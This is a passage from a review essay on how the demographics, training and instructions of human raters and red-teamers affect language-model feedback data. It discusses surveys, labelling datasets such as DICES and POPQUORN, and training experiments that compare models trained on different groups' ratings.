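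In August 2026, Anthropic reported that roughly 50,000 people had used its human feedback platforms over eleven months, producing around 133 million exchanges with its models. That is about 150 times as many people as were on its 2022 red team. Outside vendors vetted these people, and most of them could hold open-ended conversations with a model rather than only rate a fixed set of answers (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026).

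A pool of that size could partly solve the problem of rare groups without anyone planning it, since a group that makes up 1 percent of 50,000 people has 500 members. But this depends on how widely the vendors recruit and who gets which task, and a headcount doesn't measure either. If every vendor looks for fluent English speakers with degrees, the 50,000 may be no more varied than the 324 were.

Users' ratings are another possible source of variety. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* makes this argument about OpenAI, whose users in 193 countries could all give feedback by January 2024. But not all of them do, and those who click a thumbs-up button select themselves, so they may resemble the average user even less than hired annotators do.

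Disclosure about red teams is also inconsistent. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) compared six public cases, five by AI companies and one at the hacker convention DEF CON. The testers were handpicked experts, crowdworkers or members of the public at an event, and sometimes other language models. The organisers followed no common standard for what they published, and usually revealed what they spent on crowdworkers but not on experts. Feffer and colleagues propose a list of questions for every red-teaming exercise, including how diverse the team is on relevant traits, how many members come from outside the company, what subjects they know about, and which blind spots the team is likely to have. A company could answer most of these without revealing anything useful to an attacker or a competitor.

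### The training of red-teamers

Professional background has received less attention than ethnicity or nationality, but Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked at it closely in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*. They interviewed 22 people who build or reuse datasets for red-teaming, which are collections of prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The interviewees worked in eight countries on three continents, including India, Israel, South Korea and Spain. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. None had worked with an expert from outside computer science on red-teaming, though a few had done so on other projects, including one who had worked with biologists on drug discovery.

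The group is varied in nationality, but almost all of its members have similar training. The interviews suggest that this training affects how they work. Twenty of the 22 thought of red-teaming as a search problem, where they try to cover as much as possible of an enormous space of prompts and count how many attacks succeed. The other two, who came from research on language processing, thought of it as detecting offensive or contradictory text. Nineteen worked only with single prompts and answers, which leaves out any harm that builds up over a long conversation.

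The interviewees also had to decide what counted as harm, usually with little guidance. Those who reused an existing dataset tended to keep its categories. One chose mostly prompts about illegal acts, which seemed the most important and straightforward, and included fewer about false celebrity news. Another, building a dataset about social stigmas, asked people for examples and read the literature, then kept the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the US. A third was unsure whether a prompt about smoking cannabis was harmful, because the law where he worked differed from that in his home country.

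Several interviewees saw the limits of working without outside experts. One pointed out that judging instructions for making poison gas takes a specialist, and thought the field could naturally collaborate with the humanities and social sciences. The lack of outside experts therefore seems to result more from how research teams form than from hostility towards other disciplines.

It is unclear how far the finding extends to companies, because Alvarado Garcia and colleagues recruited people who had published datasets or papers, which favours academics. Only three of the 16 industry practitioners they invited accepted. Feffer and colleagues describe cases in which big developers do hire outside specialists for some tests. The study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues is better evidence about the people who write public test sets, which also matter because other researchers and companies reuse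 them.

*Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of 17 people in or close to red-teaming in China, found a wider mix of jobs. The participants included in-house and outsourced red-teamers, engineers, product managers, university researchers and one specialist in risk and crisis management. More than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience. A mix of jobs is limited evidence of varied backgrounds, since a product manager and an engineer may have taken the same degree, but it suggests that findings about who tests models depend on where researchers look.

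### The wider AI workforce

Figures for the whole AI profession are easier to find, though they include many people who never work with language models. The European think tank interface found in *AI's Missing Link* (2024) that women made up 22 percent of nearly 1.6 million AI professionals worldwide.

The gender gap in AI research is large, but researchers working in the United States are much more international than the American public. For its *Global AI Talent Tracker*, MacroPolo, a US think tank, traced the careers of researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among those at American institutions, 38 percent had taken their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. This suggests less American parochialism than critics might expect. However, these researchers are much more alike in education than the public, since nearly all of them had similar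 graduate training.

### What experts and the public think

Who works on a model matters more for its values if those people want different things from everyone else. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) asked 743 people representative of the US population, 755 crowdworkers and 175 AI practitioners how important values such as fairness, privacy and safety were in AI systems. On average, the practitioners rated these values as less important than the representative sample did, and they emphasized different ones.

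Among the public, women and Black respondents rated the values as more important than others did. But liberal respondents were the most likely to put fairness first, rather than those who said they had experienced discrimination. If that holds for annotators, a developer who recruits them by race or sex to get a certain view of fairness may be using a poor proxy for politics.

The largest recent comparison is the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In the second half of 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. It found the experts among US-based authors and speakers at AI conferences.

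| Question | AI experts | US public | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% | 39 |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% | 50 |
| AI will have a positive effect on medical care | 84% | 44% | 40 |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% | 36 |
| AI will have a positive effect on elections | 11% | 9% | 2 |
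| Worry that government regulation will not go far enough | 56% | 58% | 2 |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 57% | 55% | 2 |
| Highly concerned about bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% | 0 |

Experts expect much more good from AI than the public does, especially at work, but the two groups have nearly the same worries about bias, elections and weak regulation. An expert who expects AI to improve medicine may still look for biased answers as carefully as anyone else. The difference in optimism could matter more for faults that come from misplaced enthusiasm, such as an assistant that too readily recommends itself for a job it does badly.

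Pew's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much of the 39-point gap between experts and the public comes from the shortage of women among the experts. Among the experts, 63 percent of men but only 36 percent of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The overall figure was 56 percent, so about a quarter of the experts must have been women. If half of them had been, and the extra women had answered like those already there, the overall figure would have been about 50 percent. That would close only about 6 points of the gap, because even the women among the experts were twice as likely as the general public to expect a positive effect. Working in AI, or choosing to, goes with a more optimistic outlook among women as well as men.

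### What staff and users do with models

When a company's staff test its own model (dogfooding), differences between how they and the public use it may matter as much as differences in their opinions. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and outside economists, classified messages from users of ChatGPT's consumer versions. By June 2025, 73 percent of messages were unrelated to paid work, up from 53 percent a year earlier. Only 4.2 percent were about computer programming. In most of the rest, users asked for practical guidance, information or help with writing.

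Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025). They said they used Claude in about 60 percent of their work, most often to fix errors in code and to understand existing code.

The contrast arises partly because Anthropic surveyed technical staff about their jobs, and its employees presumably also ask Claude about things like recipes and back pain outside work. The two studies also cover different companies' products, and the ChatGPT figures leave out business customers, who may do more coding. Even so, the tasks that fill the working day at Anthropic are a small part of what the public does with ChatGPT.

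Messages about relationships and personal reflection were only 1.9 percent of the ChatGPT total, but with about 2.5 billion messages sent a day, that is nearly 50 million a day. Office use would not reproduce that traffic. Red-teamers might fill the gap, although what they test does not always match what users complain about.

### Is AI safety a monoculture?

Some critics think the problem extends to the whole field of AI safety. In *AI Safety on Whose Terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson described the field as a monoculture. They objected to a narrowly technical view of safety and called for research that treats a model as part of a society, with its institutions and conflicts, rather than a machine to be fixed in isolation. If they are right, adding more people from the same field to a test team would do little to reduce the team's blind spots.

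In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety and found a great deal of work on practical problems with present-day systems, such as models that fail on unusual inputs or whose decisions nobody can explain. This does not fit the popular image of a field concerned only with human extinction.

The review weakens one version of the monoculture claim, that everyone in AI safety studies the same risk. It counted topics rather than people, so it does less to weaken the version that matters for testing, that researchers with the same degree can study many topics and still overlook the same things. Most of the practical problems in the review are also technical. The interviews by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues fit this second version quite well, but 22 people, most of them students, are too few to settle the question for the field.

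Lazar and Nelson's complaint is also about power, since whoever defines safety decides which failures count. In the Pew results, the experts are as concerned about bias as the public is, so they do not seem blind to social harms. But they are far more confident that AI will turn out well, and a company run by such people might think it reasonable to release a model that the public would prefer it to hold back.

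### From a gap in opinion to a different model

All these surveys compare groups of people rather than models. Pew asked respondents about the future of AI, but didn't ask them to choose between two answers to, say, a question about a family quarrel. Two people who disagree about whether AI will be good for the economy may still choose the same answer every time, and if they do, replacing one with the other would not change the preference data.

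## Labelling studies: how much a rater's background changes the judgment

In a labelling study, many people of known background rate the same comments, emails or chatbot answers, and researchers compare their ratings. This task is much closer to an annotator's job than answering survey questions about the future of AI. Ordinary annotation projects are little help for such comparisons because most collect only three to five ratings per item (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*), so researchers have built special datasets, some with more than 100 ratings per item. Background affects judgments in these datasets, but people from the same group disagree with one another almost as much as they disagree with people from other groups.

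### Separating the item, the rater and the group

Suppose a rater gives a comment 4 out of 5 for offensiveness. The comment may be unusually nasty, the rater may be strict about everything, or people from the rater's group may tend to take such comments harder. A multilevel model estimates all three at once:

rating = overall average + item effect + rater effect + group effect + remainder

If the overall average is 2, the rating of 4 might be that average plus 1.2 points for the comment, 0.5 for the rater's strictness, 0.2 for the rater's group and 0.1 that the model doesn't explain. The model can separate the effects of items and raters because each item has many raters and each rater judges many items. Separating group effects from rater effects also requires many raters in each group, because with a single Black rater, that person's strictness would look like a racial difference.

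The group effect may also vary from item to item. Two groups could react alike to swearing but differently to a joke about immigrants, and a model with only one number per group would not capture this.

### How large the differences are

The main part of DICES, a dataset about chatbot safety, contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into a bad answer. Aroyo and colleagues recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming for equal numbers by age group and ethnicity, and dropped 19 for careless work. The other 104 each judged every conversation on 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, the conversation counted as "unsafe" for that rater.

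Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, fitted multilevel models to these ratings and to those of 990 other conversations, some by raters in India. In one conversation, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Of the 23 Black raters, 70 percent called this unsafe, compared with 36 percent of the 25 White raters. The researchers chose this conversation as an illustration, so its gap is probably larger than usual. Across the whole dataset, race on its own made no clear difference once the model adjusted for other traits.

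Some combinations of traits mattered. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, and East Asian women were less than half as likely as White men to do so. However, models that included such combinations predicted ratings about as well as models that left them out, and some of the groups were tiny. Homan and colleagues estimate that the odds of reporting a problem were about three times as high for Indigenous raters without a college education as for White raters, but there were only ten Indigenous raters in total, and the plausible range is 0.79 to 15.71 times. They also describe age as a strong predictor but contradict themselves about whether older or younger raters were stricter.

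A gap like the one over the lynching tree matters far more if a company goes by the majority of its raters, as it might when labelling training data, than if it reviews every conversation that even one rater objects to. At those rates, a majority of five White raters would call the conversation unsafe only 25 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for five Black raters. But at least one of the five White raters would call it unsafe 89 percent of the time.

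POPQUORN, the dataset from Pei and Jurgens's *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), covers more ordinary text. It contains 45,000 annotations from a sample of 1,484 people that matched the US population in sex, age and race. For one task, 262 of them rated 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive).

| Raters compared | Difference in average offensiveness rating |
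|---|---|
| Aged 60–64 and the youngest group | 0.31 higher |
| White and Hispanic | 0.30 higher |
| Black and White | 0.29 higher |
| Graduate degree and high school only | 0.05 higher |
| Women and men | 0.02 lower |

(The figure is for the first group in each pair relative to the second.)

In the politeness task, Black raters scored the same workplace emails 0.13 points more polite than White raters, and college graduates scored them about 0.15 points less polite than people with only a high school diploma. When other participants rewrote emails to be more polite, the average score rose by 0.8 points, so the wording affected scores several times as much as the rater's race or education did.

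These differences are less certain than they look because the statistical model has a term for each item but none for each rater. It therefore treats 50 ratings from one person as 50 independent pieces of evidence about that person's group. If differences in how strict raters are made up even 10 percent of the unexplained variation, the correct margins of error would be about 2.4 times as wide as the published ones, and the difference of 0.18 points between Black and Asian raters would no longer be statistically significant.

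Pei and Jurgens also compared their ratings with an older set of labels for the same comments. White raters' averages had a correlation of 0.66 with the old labels, and those of Black and Asian raters only about 0.4. They take this as a sign that White annotators probably produced the old labels. At least part of the gap could instead come from the number of raters in each group. With about nine raters per comment in a sample that mirrors the country, most comments would have several White raters but often only one Black rater or none, and an average of several people's ratings nearly always correlates better with another set of labels than one person's rating does.

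POPQUORN also includes a reading comprehension test. People with graduate degrees scored about 0.06 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) than those with only a high school diploma. Because most of the questions have a correct answer, this is a difference in skill.

### Beliefs and experience

Race, age and sex stand in for things that are harder to measure, such as people's beliefs and experiences. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) measured some of these beliefs directly. They asked 641 people in the United States to fill in questionnaires about their attitudes and to rate 15 social media posts. Five posts were anti-Black, five were harmless and written in African American English, and five contained swearing.

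| Rater's trait | Correlation with rating the anti-Black posts as offensive |
|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 |
| Support for unrestricted speech | −0.39 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 |
| Empathy | 0.29 |
| Being a woman rather than a man | about 0.16 |
| Being Black rather than White | about 0.10 |

(The last two figures are conversions from differences of 0.32 and 0.30 standard deviations.)

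Raters' racist beliefs account for about 26 percent of the variation in their average scores, while whether they are Black or White accounts for about 1 percent. These percentages come from squaring each trait's correlation with the scores.

The comparison somewhat overstates how much beliefs matter. The questionnaire on racist beliefs partly measures whether people deny that racial inequality exists, and one of the posts claimed that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal". Someone who agrees with a post will find it less offensive, so part of the correlation is close to true by definition. In a second study, with 173 raters, 571 more varied posts and one-question versions of the scales, the links between beliefs and ratings were weaker, though most were in the same direction.

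Even so, the results for African American English weaken the case for fixing labels by recruiting raters by race. Earlier research had found that people and software often mistake this dialect for offensive language. Sap and colleagues expected White raters to find harmless posts in the dialect more offensive than Black raters did, but found no significant difference. In the second study, conservative raters rated posts in the dialect as more offensive and more racist than other raters did.

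Homan and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Kumar and others in which 17,280 people rated social media posts. LGBTQ+ raters were more likely to call a post toxic, which fits the idea that people who have been targets are more alert to toxicity. But people who often saw others being targeted were less likely to call a post toxic, perhaps because they had got used to it.

### How groups can differ while their members disagree

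If a joke offends 60 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B, a large enough survey would reliably detect the difference. But two people picked at random from the same group would agree about the joke 51 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for two people from different groups. If the groups are equal in size, membership accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in people's answers.

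Knowing someone's group doesn't help to guess their answer. The best guess for a member of group A is "offended", which is right 60 percent of the time. For a member of group B, either guess is right half the time. Overall, these guesses are right 55 percent of the time, the same as guessing "offended" for everyone.

Statisticians use the term "ecological fallacy" for the mistake of expecting an individual to answer as their group does on average. Orlikowski, Röttger, Cimiano and Hovy applied the idea to labelling in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), after finding that demographic data did not improve a model that already had each rater's identity as an input.

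The example also shows that a token quota can mislead. If a developer hires one person from each group, there is a 20 percent chance that only the member of B is offended, even though offence is more common in A. With 100 people from each group, the chance of getting the order wrong falls to about 7 percent. A quota therefore has to be large to represent a group's average opinion, and even then a single average would hide the 40 percent of group A who were not offended. Homan and colleagues suggest that developers who can't afford many raters should have each person judge fewer items, so that more people can judge each one.

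Suppose the real cause is a belief that such jokes do harm, and that 80 percent of people who hold it are offended, compared with 20 percent of those who don't. If two-thirds of group A and half of group B hold the belief, 60 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B will be offended, as above. Changing the mix of groups among the raters can then shift the share offended by at most 10 points, while changing how many hold the belief can shift it by up to 60.

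But choosing raters for their beliefs comes close to choosing the labels in advance. A developer who hires only people who think hate speech is harmful has more or less decided how strict the model will be. A demographic quota is less precise, but it doesn't decide the labels beforehand. If raters are supposed to hold authority on behalf of the public, in Coyne's sense, a quota or a random sample is also easier to defend than a test of opinions.

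### Predicting how a person will rate

Researchers have tested the ecological-fallacy argument by training language models to predict how each rater would judge a text. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets, including parts of DICES and POPQUORN, into a collection of nearly 148,000 ratings by 2,614 people. They gave a model the text alone, the text with the rater's age, sex, race and education, or the text with an arbitrary number that identified the rater.

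For raters whose other answers the model had seen in training, demographic data improved the predictions a little. The rater's ID number improved them much more, and adding demographic data to the ID number did not improve them further. For raters the model had not seen in training, demographic data made almost no difference.

The small gain for familiar raters came mostly from people with a combination of traits that nobody else in the test data shared, so their demographic profile identified them as individuals. When many raters had the same profile, the model gained little from it. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that the demographic patterns may be too weak to learn, and cite earlier work in which rater characteristics explained less than 10 percent of the variation in every dataset examined.

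Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, found even smaller shares. No single trait explained more than 1.7 percent of the disagreement about an item in DICES, 2.6 percent in POPQUORN, or 6.2 percent in the cross-cultural dataset D3CODE. Overall agreement was between 63 and 71 percent, and two raters from the same group were at most 3.1 percentage points more likely to agree than two from different groups.

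The researchers argue that studies of individual predictions understate how useful demographics are. Much of one person's rating reflects personal quirks that no demographic profile can explain. Averaging the ratings of n people divides the variance from these quirks by n but preserves any difference between groups. When the researchers had language models reason about each rater's background, the accuracy of individual predictions barely changed (from 58.7 to 58.8 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent). But the squared error in predicting what share of all raters would find a text offensive fell by a third, from 0.191 to 0.128.

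That improvement may overstate the value of demographics. A model that receives the same text for every rater will tend to give the same yes or no each time, so its average will be close to 0 or 100 percent. Anything that makes its answers vary will pull the average towards the middle, where the true figure usually is. But Wang and colleagues also found that the models ranked the texts by offensiveness more accurately, which variation alone would not obviously cause.

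In *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, Cai and Zafarani (2026) divided a hate speech dataset into training and test sets in 1,400 ways. Demographic data helped most when raters had mostly agreed about the training examples but disagreed about the test examples. More training data also helped, as did an "unclear" option between hateful and not hateful, and test raters with the same combinations of traits as people in the training set.

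The researchers measured how often the model scored a hateful comment higher than a harmless one, where guessing would achieve 50 percent. Adding demographic data raised this from 64.7 to 66.0 percent in a favourable case and not at all in an unfavourable one. In the favourable case, shuffling the demographic data among raters removed the gain. Results on POPQUORN varied much more. One small model gained 7.5 points after training with demographic data, while another lost 8 points when the researchers only mentioned the rater's traits in the prompt.

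The strongest evidence that demographics help predict ratings comes from *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025). Its system sends each rating to specialised parts of a network according to the rater's traits. It outperformed the other models for every demographic group on a toxicity dataset with over 17,000 raters, and did well on two other datasets where raters often disagreed. On DICES, where demographics predict little, a simpler model did better. The system also models each rater individually, and in four of the five datasets at least 85 percent of the test raters also appeared in the training data, so it is hard to say how much of its success is due to demographics. The toxicity result is more convincing because only 40 percent of that dataset's test raters appeared in training.

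These findings are consistent with the ecological-fallacy argument, because demographic data can improve an estimate of what a population thinks even if it hardly helps predict how one hired annotator will label.

### The subject makes a difference

Differences between groups of raters seem to be largest when the text is about one of those groups. Orlikowski and colleagues make this point about the study by Sap and colleagues, who chose posts directly about race in America. Some red-teaming projects use in-group raters for the same reason.

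Differences between groups of raters can be very small on everyday dilemmas. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, a study led by Google researchers, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) had 550 people judge more than 2,200 requests for advice, such as whether a manager should admit being afraid to a frightened team. Ten people chose between two courses of action for each request. Raters from England and from the United States both preferred the more assertive action 49 percent of the time. Women preferred the more empathetic action 41 percent of the time and men 43 percent. The largest gap among the main groups was between raters under 35, who chose the more empathetic action 47 percent of the time, and those aged 45 to 54, who chose it 41 percent.

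This is good evidence that a pool with too many men, or too many Americans, doesn't necessarily skew every kind of advice. However, the raters were mostly American or British, and Taubenfeld and colleagues did not break the results down by race, religion or politics. An average over hundreds of dilemmas can also hide differences that cancel out. If one group favoured standing up to parents but not to bosses, and another favoured the reverse, both could have the same assertiveness score.

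*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), the widest of these projects geographically, links the backgrounds and stated preferences of 1,500 people from 75 countries to their ratings of 21 language models in 8,011 live conversations. The conversations focus on subjects where people are likely to disagree. The dataset includes samples that match the British and American censuses, and the paper uses three case studies to argue for choosing carefully who supplies feedback. Live conversations are more realistic than a fixed list of comments, but they make it harder to tell why ratings differ. If Kenyans and Canadians rate a model differently, they may have different standards or may have asked it about different things.

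A different pool of raters can easily change which of 21 models ranks first, but the change may matter less than it seems. For example, British raters might give one model 71 out of 100 and another 70, while Americans give them 69 and 70. A British pool would pick the first model and an American pool the second, but neither group would lose more than a point either way. The size of each group's loss is therefore more informative than which model wins.

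### What the instructions decide

Most of these studies asked people for their own opinion. Commercial annotators usually work from the client's written rules, which may leave much less room for opinion. Sap and colleagues deliberately gave their raters no definition of offensiveness. They note that many hate speech datasets came from annotators who had to follow detailed definitions, some of whom the datasets' creators had picked for their liberal views. They think this could reduce the variation between raters. Other researchers have found bias against African American English in some of those datasets, so the labels aren't necessarily fair.

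Milagros Miceli and Julian Posada studied outsourced annotation in Argentina and Venezuela for *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022). They found that clients' instructions reflected the clients' view of the world, and that workers who badly needed the income tended to follow those instructions. Annotators' backgrounds may matter little in such workplaces and in OpenAI's InstructGPT project.

Google's in-house safety specialists, who write the guidelines for raters, also labelled the 350 conversations in DICES. They disagreed with the majority of raters in 34 percent of cases, and in nearly all of these the specialists said "unsafe" while the majority said "safe". The specialists may have recognised harms that others missed, or they may have been applying company policy that ordinary people don't share. The disagreement is much larger than most of the demographic differences in the same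 data.

Quality checks narrow the range of opinion further. Homan and colleagues treated unusually frequent disagreement with other raters as one sign that a rater was unreliable, though they reviewed each case by hand before removing anyone.

To separate the effect of instructions from that of background, researchers would need to give the same mix of people several sets of instructions, and none of these datasets was collected that way. The nearest comparison comes from Anthropic's early preference data, where the reward models trained on helpfulness and on harmlessness ratings were 48 points apart in how often they preferred a harmful answer. The two sets of raters also had different prompts, but few differences between demographic groups are nearly that large.

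### From a different label to a different model

Labelling studies show raters a bad answer, so they measure whether people recognise a problem but not whether they would have run into it themselves.

A difference in labels may also never reach the model, because RLHF usually relies on comparisons instead of scores. Suppose one rater scores two answers 4 and 3 for offensiveness, and a more lenient rater scores them 3 and 2. Both prefer the second answer, so they contribute the same comparison. A group's uniform strictness, like that of the older raters in POPQUORN, would therefore have no effect on a reward model trained this way. Only differences that depend on the item can change which answer a rater prefers, and these are harder to estimate than average strictness.

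Strictness does matter if a developer uses the scores directly, for example to train a filter that blocks anything above a certain score. Sap and colleagues found that scores for anti-Black posts from Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity detector, correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who held more racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people who held fewer. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Even a clear difference would not have shown that the annotators caused it, since the choice of texts or the training method could also have done so.

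## Training experiments: what happens to a model when the raters change

Researchers can test whether differences between raters affect a model by training copies of it on different groups' ratings and comparing the results. In the most thorough experiment of this kind, changing the group had a small effect, and changing how the researchers combined the ratings had a larger one. Other teams have kept the ratings the same and changed the base model or the example answers it imitates, and found that these also affect the values a model expresses.

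### The same responses, different raters

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five responses to prompts about gender, many of them hostile, and rated each response on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. In total, they gave 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses. The responses came from a model without safety filtering, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy.

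Men rated the responses "18% less toxic" than women did, a figure that describes a difference in odds. If half of women agreed that a response was toxic, about 45 percent of men would. By the same conversion, if half of White raters found a response emotionally aware, about 59 percent of Black raters would, and if half of liberals did, about 56 percent of conservatives would. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

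Ali and colleagues then trained separate copies of seven open models on each group's ratings. The models had 1 billion to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They used direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that skips the reward model. The groups in each comparison contributed the same number of ratings. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the trained models' responses for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness as either 0 or 1.

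| Raters whose judgments trained the model | Quality scored | Average difference across seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals rather than conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White rather than Black raters | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Women rather than men | Toxicity | −0.035 |

All three differences are statistically significant. The first means that about five more responses in every 100 counted as emotionally aware.

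These effects did not measurably carry over from one quality to the other. For example, models trained on women's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness from models trained on men's. But the two qualities are related. When the researchers used everyone's ratings, training a model only to avoid toxicity raised its emotional awareness by 0.068, nearly as much as training it for emotional awareness (0.083). A gap of a few hundredths between groups in one quality may still produce a gap in the other, but one too small to detect.

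### Whose standard the judge applies

Black and conservative raters had found the original responses more emotionally aware than White and liberal raters did, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower. Higher ratings need not produce a higher-scoring model, because training relies on comparisons between responses, where a group's general generosity or strictness cancels out. Generous raters may also give many responses the same rating, which would leave fewer usable comparisons for an equal number of ratings.

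The scores may also reflect GPT-4o-mini's own standard. If it rates emotional awareness more as White liberals would, models trained on White or liberal ratings will score higher, even if every group taught its own standard equally well. Two human experts checked 50 responses and agreed with the automated scores about 85 percent of the time. This suggests that gross errors are uncommon, but it cannot show that GPT-4o-mini is neutral between groups. A better test would be to have Black and White raters judge the responses of both models.

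Raters within each group also agreed only modestly with one another. Krippendorff's alpha for their toxicity ratings was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Only 138 participants were Black, so each group in the ethnicity comparison had at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. A different sample of 138 White raters might have produced a noticeably different model.

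Using seven models does not solve this problem, because all seven were trained on ratings from the same people. Ali and colleagues report no comparison between models trained on two random halves of one group. If models trained on two different sets of women also differed by 0.035, the gap between the women's and men's models would be weak evidence of a difference between women and men. The results are therefore stronger evidence that changing the raters changes a model than that women, liberals or White people in general would change it in a particular direction.

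### How the ratings are combined

Ali and colleagues also varied several technical choices while using everyone's toxicity ratings. Toxicity fell by 0.242 compared with an untrained model when they trained on every individual rating, by 0.158 when they used the majority verdict on each response, and by 0.039 when they kept only responses on which all raters agreed.

Comparing these figures directly with the 0.035 for women and men would be misleading, because 0.035 is a difference between two trained models. The table shows all the results as differences of that kind.

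| Change to the training | Difference in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 |
| Five-point scale instead of yes or no | 0.044 |
| Every rating instead of the majority verdict | 0.084 |
| DPO instead of a rival training method, GRPO | 0.139 |
| Every rating instead of unanimous verdicts only | 0.203 |

(The researchers tested DPO against GRPO while training for both qualities at once.)

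By this measure, replacing majority votes with individual ratings had about 2.4 times the effect of replacing male raters with female raters. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters carries useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority views, which reduces safety.

The amount of data could explain part of this. The researchers equalised the number of ratings across groups of people but not across methods of combining ratings. Raters disagreed about roughly 85 percent of responses, so the unanimous set contained only about 260 examples, compared with 5,475 individual ratings in the full set. That difference could be enough to explain why unanimity did so badly. It cannot explain the majority vote's poor result, because averaging also leaves one label per response but reduced toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as keeping every rating.

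A more likely reason is that majority voting works badly with about three raters and five possible answers. If three people rate a response 2, 3 and 5, there is no majority. The researchers broke such ties at random, which keeps one person's rating and discards the other two. Using a single rater for every response reduced toxicity by 0.146, close to the majority vote's 0.158. Averaging uses all three ratings, giving 3 after rounding in this example. These results are good evidence against discarding ratings, but weaker evidence that minority views make a model safer, since averaging also blurs those views.

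### A group's own model may not represent it

A group's ratings may change a model without making it better at representing that group. *Whose Preferences?* (Lerner, Ash and colleagues, 2024) tested this with pairs of online comments, many of them toxic, that were alike except for the people they mentioned, such as Catholics in one and women in the other. A thousand people said whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment and keep the other, and guessed what the average American would say.

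The researchers combined these labels with an older set and used each group's labels to train a version of BERT, an early language model that sorts text instead of writing it. They then tested how well each version predicted every group's labels. The scores below are percentages, and guessing would give 50.

| Group to predict | Model trained on that group | Best model trained on a contrasting group |
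|---|---|---|
| Women | 62.0 | 62.7 |
| Men | 59.8 | 60.7 |
| White | 66.5 | 58.1 |
| Non-White | 55.6 | 58.4 |
| Under 38 | 60.5 | 55.0 |
| 38 and over | 59.1 | 62.9 |
| Democrats | 57.7 | 58.0 |
| Independents | 62.2 | 63.9 |
| Republicans | 58.9 | 58.8 |

A group's own model performed best in only three of the nine cases, and for Republicans the margin was a tenth of a point. Several of the gaps are within the margin of error. But the models did differ significantly by the gender, race and age of the people who labelled their training data. Some groups were also easier to predict, whichever model the researchers used. Lerner and colleagues suggest that this may be because the groups had unequal amounts of data and different levels of internal disagreement.

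The researchers trained every version of the model on the older labels, which were mostly guesses about what the average American thinks. The women's model therefore learned women's guesses rather than their own opinions. Women's and men's guesses may be more alike than their opinions, so the experiment is a weak test of whether a model can learn a group's personal values. Its results are consistent with the wide disagreement within groups in the labelling studies.

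Lerner and colleagues also combined the groups' models in an equal-weight vote. The combination predicted eight of the nine groups significantly better than one model trained on all the labels. The score rose from 56.5 to 60.5 percent for non-White raters and from 63.0 to 68.4 percent for White raters. Since the majority gained at least as much as the minority, better representation may not be the main cause. Several models voting together usually beat one, so a vote among models trained on random subsets of raters would help show how much of the gain depends on demographics.

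### From neutral conversations to unrelated opinions

Raters might also pass on opinions about subjects that never came up in training. A small, informal experiment tested this with neutral conversations from the PRISM dataset. It used four copies of a model with only half a billion parameters, each trained on about 600 comparisons from raters in one country (the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile or Mexico). None matched survey opinions from its raters' country reliably better than those from the other countries. All four were closer to American and British opinion than to Chilean or Mexican opinion, which suggests that the base model mattered more than the raters.

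The copies trained on American and British ratings differed slightly in style, for instance in how often they used colons. A program that tried to tell their writing apart was right 53 percent of the time, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. This is some evidence against a large, automatic transfer of opinions, but the model was so small and the comparisons so few that the experiment could easily have missed a modest one.

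### Values learned from example answers

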